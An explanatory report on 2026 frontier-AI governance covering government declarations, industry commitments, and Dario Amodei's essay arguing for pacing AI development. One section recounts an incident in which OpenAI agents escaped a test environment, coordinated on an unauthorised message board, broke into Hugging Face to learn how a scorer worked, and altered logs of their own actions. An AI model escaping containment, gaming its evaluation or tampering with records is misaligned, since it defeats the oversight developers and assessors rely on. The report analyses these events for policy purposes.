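# Government Declarations on Controlling Frontier AI: The September 2026 Call and Dario Amodei's Essay

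## What political declarations are, and what happened in the summer of 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a short statement on the dangers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, started the initiative. The signatories ask companies to test such systems before release and United Nations member states to explore a new international institution for AI. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a much longer essay on the same dangers. He argues that AI companies, including his own, must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

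The essay appeared shortly before the Call and may have influenced it. The Call mentions warnings from scientists and executives and welcomes "recently launched initiatives", but it names no person, company or plan. Amodei can make commitments only for Anthropic. The Call's signatories lead governments, which can make law, but they made none by signing.

### Frontier models and the companies that build them

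A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, translate a contract and discuss a medical scan, whereas older systems each did one job. Because the definition is relative, last year's frontier model no longer qualifies once developers release something stronger.

Few companies can afford to build such models, and most of them are American. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among the employers of those who signed an open letter in July, along with smaller firms such as Thinking Machines and London's Inherent Laboratories. Elon Musk's xAI also builds such models. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted Amodei as ranking China "second only to the United States in AI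 capabilities" and as the country most likely to overtake the United States. One Chinese developer is Z.ai of Beijing, whose GLM 5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run on their own machines.

Neither the United States nor China signed the Call. Most of its signatories govern countries that use frontier models but do not build them. They can set conditions for selling a model in their own countries, but they have no direct authority over how a company in California or Beijing trains one.

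### Declarations, soft law and binding rules

A political declaration is a text in which governments state shared aims without taking on legal obligations. A recent example is the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which the French presidency issued on 9 November. The same text appears on the Dutch government's website as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), under the label "diplomatic statement". It opens with "We reaffirm our shared interest and common responsibility", which is typical of political declarations in that no court could find a state in breach of it.

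Soft law is a wider term for standards and commitments that influence conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce as such, whether governments, companies or professional bodies write them. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page pact provides for "four layers of controls and auditing" and that Trump described it as "morally binding". It creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that signs and then does nothing does not risk a fine, though it does risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later.

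A binding rule is a legal duty, in a statute, regulation or treaty, whose breach has legal consequences. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, contains several. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. Because a statute needs a definition that doesn't change every few months, SB 53 identifies frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. States have so far led AI regulation in the United States, as Lotz (2026) observes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

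These categories sometimes overlap. Company executives signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, so the same document is a political declaration for France and something closer to an industry pledge for OpenAI. Strong wording does not make a declaration legally binding. The Call's signatories want "mandatory pre-deployment testing", which means compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a model's release. The word "mandatory" would have legal effect only if a legislature or regulator wrote the requirement into law.

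### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

Much of the alarm in both texts stems from an event in July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI was using a set of security problems called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents, meaning that they pursued a task over many steps and used software tools with little or no human direction. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype for internal research. For the test, the company had switched off safeguards that it applies to its public products.

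The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment. They escaped, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a large online library of AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack it. Early accounts assumed that only one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The scale became clear only in late August. Investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on a message board they had improvised without permission, and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack.

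Accounts of the motive also changed. In July OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the outside investigators reached a different conclusion. They found that by the time of the attack the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, but lacked a way to make those answers look legitimate to the automatic scorer. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they also put considerable effort into altering the records of their own actions.

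The correction makes the incident more troubling. Developers have long known that models trained by trial and error may find unintended ways to earn a high score, a failure called reward hacking. Tampering with the record is worse, because developers and outside assessors rely on such records to learn what a model did.

OpenAI was slow to detect the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that led OpenAI's staff to the improvised message board, after which they decided to let the test continue. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July it found evidence that its agents were the attackers. When OpenAI announced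 this on 21 July, in its first statement, it credited its own security team with discovering the activity. That credit was accurate only in a narrow sense, because the internal alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

Hugging Face then reconstructed the attack from its own logs. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the company's security team first tried Anthropic's Claude models, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack code, so the team used Z.ai's GLM 5.2 instead. OpenAI investigated internally with help from the security company CrowdStrike and published a 37-page report on 26 August. METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, published a 91-page outside study the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning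 and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

That study is the best outside evidence on what the agents did, but it has limits. OpenAI requested it and confined it to the week from 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. The company did hand over around 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' step-by-step written reasoning, which outsiders rarely get to see. Forlini points out that OpenAI's own report covers the whole period but omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents.

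The direct harm was modest. According to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also entered four accounts on four other services. Amodei concedes that no one was hurt and that "the economic damage was minimal", but he is concerned about what a more capable group of agents would do if it behaved the same way.

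The July attack was not an isolated incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe cases at Anthropic. The Call names neither company. It says only that capable AI systems have recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", which closely fits the July attack.

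### AI that helps to build AI

Amodei gives another reason for slowing down, which comes before the incident in his essay. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

This process is called recursive self-improvement. A model writes code, proposes experiments and analyses results for the next model. The next model is better at these tasks, so the one after it arrives sooner or improves by more, and the loop repeats. Writers use the term in two ways. Amodei uses it for a process that has already started across the industry, with human researchers still involved. Lotz uses it more strictly, for a model's ability to build better versions of itself without human guidance. In his November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls the strict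 version "full" recursive self-improvement and proposes speed limits to prevent it.

In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models, which could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, now wrote most of the code at the big AI developers. Research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", whose opening lines thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research itself, and that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

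The companies made these assessments of their own laboratories. Outsiders see a model only when it is released or when something goes wrong, so the people who can best observe the acceleration also have a financial stake in it. They were asking for limits on their own work, which counts in their favour. The statement had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's, and more than 1,200 a day later.

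The employees' request was more cautious than Amodei's demand in September. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they asked the United States government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary. Six weeks later, Amodei held that a slowdown had become necessary.

The AI companies' reason for turning to a government appears in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and hardly changes the overall pace, so each needs some assurance that the others will slow down too. A declaration can announce a common intention, but unless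 someone can check compliance and penalise a breach, each company still has the same reason to press ahead.

### The documents, July to November 2026

- **21 July:** OpenAI acknowledges that its models broke into Hugging Face.
- **28 July:** Employees of leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **29 July:** Hugging Face releases its own analysis of the attack.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish their investigation.
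- **12 September:** Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier". The full text is on the site of the French journal Le Grand Continent the same day, in Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026).
- **21 September:** Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission publish the Call.
- **29 September:** President Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.
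- **9 November:** Leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and executives of ten companies sign the Paris Call, as listed in Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.
- **30 November:** Amodei publishes Part 2, with an outline for legislation on frontier AI.

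## Earlier summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

When the Call appeared, governments had been issuing joint statements on AI for almost three years, most prominently at four international summits. These were held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. No government took on legal duties at these summits. By the last one, the number of signatories had roughly tripled, and the catastrophic risks that dominated the first summit had almost disappeared from the declarations.

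| Text | Signatories | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; later counts are slightly higher | No | Yes | No |
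| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the first summit on frontier AI safety. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The participants' concerns included cyberattacks, biotechnology and loss of control, in which a model does something its developers never intended. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face was both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

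The signatories made modest commitments to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop safety policies at home, accepting that national approaches could differ. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. No signatory promised to test a model before release or to stop one. The text contains no deadlines, only a plan to meet again in 2024.

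The summit had two lasting results, which ministers described in a statement to the UK Parliament. The government had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models and studies their risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, would lead an international report on the state of the science. An early version of that report came out at the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation. The project has continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February 2026.

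The declaration mentions neither the institute nor the report. Britain founded the institute on its own authority. The signatories can more plausibly claim some credit for the report, because its value depends on governments with different policies accepting the same account of the evidence. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they intended to use the report to guide their policies.

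At Bletchley, four leading developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the British institute that access. The Call's signatories later asked for such testing to be mandatory.

### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit, which produced three government texts. The Australian government collected them in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In the Seoul Declaration, leaders placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety as "interrelated goals" and annexed a statement of intent on cooperation in safety science. The next day, ministers from a larger group of countries signed a longer and more specific text. China signed none of the three,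 though it did not rule out taking part in future.

The ministers went further than anyone had at Bletchley in describing what a dangerous model could do. It might meaningfully help non-state groups trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and set themselves "the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government called this a first step towards global standards in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

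The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. That plan was the closest governments came at any of the four summits to agreeing on limits for frontier models, but the idea had dropped out of the summit texts within nine months.

The safety institutes fared better. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that leaders agreed at Seoul to launch an international network of them. The Seoul texts probably helped create this network, since it required several governments to agree. They had less to do with the founding of the institutes, because the leaders were praising bodies that some countries had already set up. Two institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

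Sixteen companies signed their own promises at the summit, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of which is in the policy archive AGORA. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai. Four more companies joined later.

Each company agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

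That is a strong promise, but the companies kept control of its terms. They would choose the thresholds and judge whether a model had crossed them, taking advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. They could also change their approach later, provided they explained why in public.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and moved the emphasis to access, jobs, energy and economic development. The version of the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) uses the word "risks" only once, about the integrity of information. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not ask whether companies had met those commitments, although the deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell that week.

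The organisers made the change to narrow inequalities between countries, help developing countries build their own AI capacity and prevent a few companies from dominating the market. Cambodia and Senegal both signed. Governments like theirs have no frontier developer to supervise, so affordable access to AI is a more immediate problem for them than a foreign laboratory's internal testing procedures.

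The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, and neither immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). British officials later objected that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. China and most of the European Union signed. The total depends on the date of the list. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists 64 signatories, four more than the Canadian version.

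Some results of the Paris summit are easy to trace, but they concern energy and the environment. The International Energy Agency announced an observatory on energy, AI and data centres, to open that April, as Climate Action reported. A coalition for environmentally sustainable AI started with 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French ecology ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). The sponsors of both projects announced them at the summit, but the summit statement did not create either one, and its signatories only welcomed the observatory. They also reaffirmed support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations, which UN members had already agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024.

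### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit completed the summits' shift away from frontier AI risks. Its declaration, which the Indian embassy in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has seven themes, called *chakras*, including skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. It does not use the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". A short passage on "secure and trusted AI" supports technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The declaration describes nearly every project it mentions as voluntary, non-binding or both.

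The New Delhi Declaration attracted more support than any earlier summit declaration. By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, Russia, Iran and Israel all endorsed it, which suggests that its terms are unlikely to constrain any of them.

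India presented the declaration as a matter of fairness. The state broadcaster's report, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), stresses economic growth, social good and the principle that all of humanity should share in AI's benefits. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many participants hoped middle powers could gain some influence over a technology that a few American and Chinese companies dominate. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the meeting, which took place five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, as a decisive turn away from "theoretical hazards".

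Critics usually complained that the summit produced plenty of investment but few obligations. Fortune called it "thinner on binding commitments", and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration. The companies' pledges had also changed. The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, covered in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026), deal with data on how people use AI and do not address severe risks.

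The organisers were right that the earlier summits had offered little to countries without their own AI industries. But the declaration offers just as little on the organisers' own priorities, since it sets no budget or deadline for its plans to widen access. There is also no public sign that it led to new safety tests or a new company framework.

Each host set the agenda, and most guests signed what the host had drafted. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text. Signatures are therefore weak evidence of what a government believes and even weaker evidence of what it will do. The series of declarations should not be read as a record of governments changing their minds about catastrophic risk.

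### Whether companies kept their promises

AI companies began making voluntary commitments before the summits. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on topics including testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched what the 16 signatories had published before the end of 2024 for evidence that each company met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

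The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy to obtain the model itself. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and nobody received full marks on the three indicators involved.)

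A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Companies have good reasons to keep some security arrangements private, and for most of the commitments they had never promised to publish proof. Other scores are too generous. Several companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound even though they had no models that produced either.

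The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but companies would do that anyway to sell their products. The White House had not set up a way to monitor companies' progress, so Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report it.

An easier test of the Seoul commitments is whether a company published a safety framework. Shortly after the February 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not fully kept their commitments. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 eventual signatories had a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other eight, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on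 its devices, and six had published nothing, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Z.ai still lacked a full framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

It is uncertain how many of the 12 frameworks exist because of the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that companies began publishing such policies in September 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one before the summit, and the Seoul commitments were modeled on those policies, so the summit cannot have caused them. It is more likely to have prompted the other nine companies' frameworks, which they published after promising to do so. Cohere's dates from February 2025, the month of the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign the commitments, had published no framework by the end of 2025.

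This comparison is suggestive at best, because companies willing to write a framework are probably also more willing to sign a promise to write one. European and Californian law now refers to these frameworks, so companies may be revising them for legal reasons that have little to do with the Seoul commitments.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with methods already in use.

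These figures rate what companies had written, not what the companies did, against a benchmark that Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which are far less demanding than the rules for a nuclear power station, so a company could have kept every Seoul promise and still scored badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

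One of their findings bears directly on Seoul, where the companies had agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" about important decisions, including whether to pause development. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has breached a threshold that it never clearly defined. xAI had included specific capability thresholds in a draft but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyberattack skills.

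By 2026 some companies had backed away from the promise not to develop or deploy a model that was too dangerous. For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from before 3 June, and gave none higher than a C+. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some had made a pause conditional on what their competitors did. Anthropic's change came with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, the month of the New Delhi summit.

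The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that it has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral, which received the lowest grade, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models openly. Neither objection affects the finding on pause pledges, because it is based on changes in the companies' own policies. It is less clear whether those changes broke the Seoul commitments, since the signatories had reserved the right to revise their approach if they gave public reasons.

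While loosening these pledges, some of the same companies endorsed a pause in principle. Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the chief executive of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. No company offered to pause first, and according to the Future of Life Institute, all of them said that several well-resourced developers, in countries including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify.

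## Amodei's essay: the case for slowing down and the three-step plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei still holds that a slowdown needs coordination, but he looks for something his company can do in the meantime. The first step of his plan is to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic could do at once. The second is an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and the third is an agreement that includes authoritarian states. The goal, which he calls pacing, is for AI capabilities to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Companies would keep training new models, and he writes that progress "will still seem fast".

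### From transparency laws to pacing

In January, Amodei already described AI as an existential risk in *The Adolescence of Technology*. But as Puel recalls, he still thought it essentially impossible to slow development, because autocracies would press on if democracies held back. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he thought "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", which would require every frontier developer to disclose more about its models and the problems it finds in them.

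In June, Amodei asked for more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The essay opens with Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello, to illustrate how slowly political institutions move compared with AI. Amodei proposed compulsory testing like aviation's, where an aircraft has to pass a safety review before it carries passengers. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation would undergo third-party tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or recall a model that failed. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism.

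A system like this controls what reaches the public, but it does little about what happens inside a company before release, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. It also doesn't limit how quickly one model follows another.

The idea of a limit on speed came from the July staff letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories wrote that the world lacks the "technical and governance tools" to deliberately slow the whole frontier, and they called for an international effort to develop them. Besides Amodei, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, so the request had support from senior leaders at rival companies.

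Some signatories added personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the American government became involved. Amodei's September plan is close to Schulman's suggestion.

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, recounts that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in the days before the essay and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% within ten years.

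### The argument

Amodei begins with the benefits of AI. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. On this view, every delay means more people die, which helps explain why he wants any slowdown to be limited. In his November sequel, Amodei still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of these benefits and partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

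Amodei's first premise is that AI now speeds up its own development, so its capabilities could improve faster than people learn to understand and control it.

The second premise comes from the July attack. Amodei distinguishes the agents' misalignment (pursuing aims or using methods their developers did not intend) from their capability. The agents were so misaligned that they sacrificed themselves for the group's success, but in his view they were not capable enough to do much damage. An equally misaligned but more capable group could have caused a catastrophe. He also rejects the idea that the attack was one company's failure, and thinks every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them.

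These premises lead to the essay's most quoted forecast. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could be capable of taking over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under common remote control, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it. He estimates the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without adequate safeguards. He bases the forecast on how the July agents behaved and on his judgement of how fast capabilities are improving, but offers no calculation.

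A slowdown would only postpone the danger unless people could use the time to reduce it, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks that made little sense because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment risks to trying to learn human psychology from "experiments on bacteria".

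Models now show these behaviours, and researchers can study them directly. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong otherwise. He believes that if slowing down gave developers even one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent that time on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He adds that society needs time to decide how it wants to use the technology. Many Americans seem to agree about the speed. In an Associated Press-NORC poll cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast.

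### Step one: embedded evaluators

The first step is to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each frontier company. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training process. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

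He proposes this because, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company can look for what is missing. The outside investigators of the July attack arrived only after the damage had occurred, whereas evaluators with permanent desks might have learned in June that agents were using an unauthorised message board.

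Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting company Accenture, within a week. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be allowed to see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

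METR followed in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said the company was also working with another evaluator, SecureBio, and had begun talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack. It said evaluators should be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company they assess or depending on it financially. That standard is sensible, but it is not obvious how it applies to Accenture, which is building this line of business with Anthropic and earns money by helping other companies adopt AI.

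Anthropic's proposals for legislation are stricter on this point. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a framework under which large developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. The framework also includes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. The voluntary version has no such system, so Anthropic chooses its own evaluators.

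Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes station supervisors alongside a bank's employees. Critics attacked this comparison more than any other part of the first step. Bank supervisors work for the state, and Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that they have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or order it to stop training a model.

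Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, goes further and argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks that if METR were held to the rules for financial auditors, it would probably have to withdraw. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as permanent, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given.

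The objection about authority is hard to answer, and Amodei concedes part of it by asking governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. The objection about independence is weaker than it looked in September, because METR has since publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold", the point at which automated research is supposed to start causing concern.

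The companion study from the same day shows how much depends on the terms of access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said this information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who wants to slow the field down. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that important evidence was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. Trusting METR instead of Anthropic is an improvement, but a smaller one than the word "verification" suggests.

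The plan also has a gap. Amodei describes embedded evaluators as the key to verifying "any pacing commitments", but in the first step Anthropic agreed to let outsiders check its work without committing to a slower pace. Limits on pace come in the second step. Puel noted that no laboratory had previously committed to unilateral measures of this kind, but still called them modest.

### Step two: coordination among companies in democracies

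In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to what Amodei calls "the rate of unchecked AI progress". The standards are easier, since companies in many industries write technical standards together. Limiting the rate of progress is harder because American and European competition rules generally forbid rivals to agree to restrict output or hold back products, and a good motive is a weak defence. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

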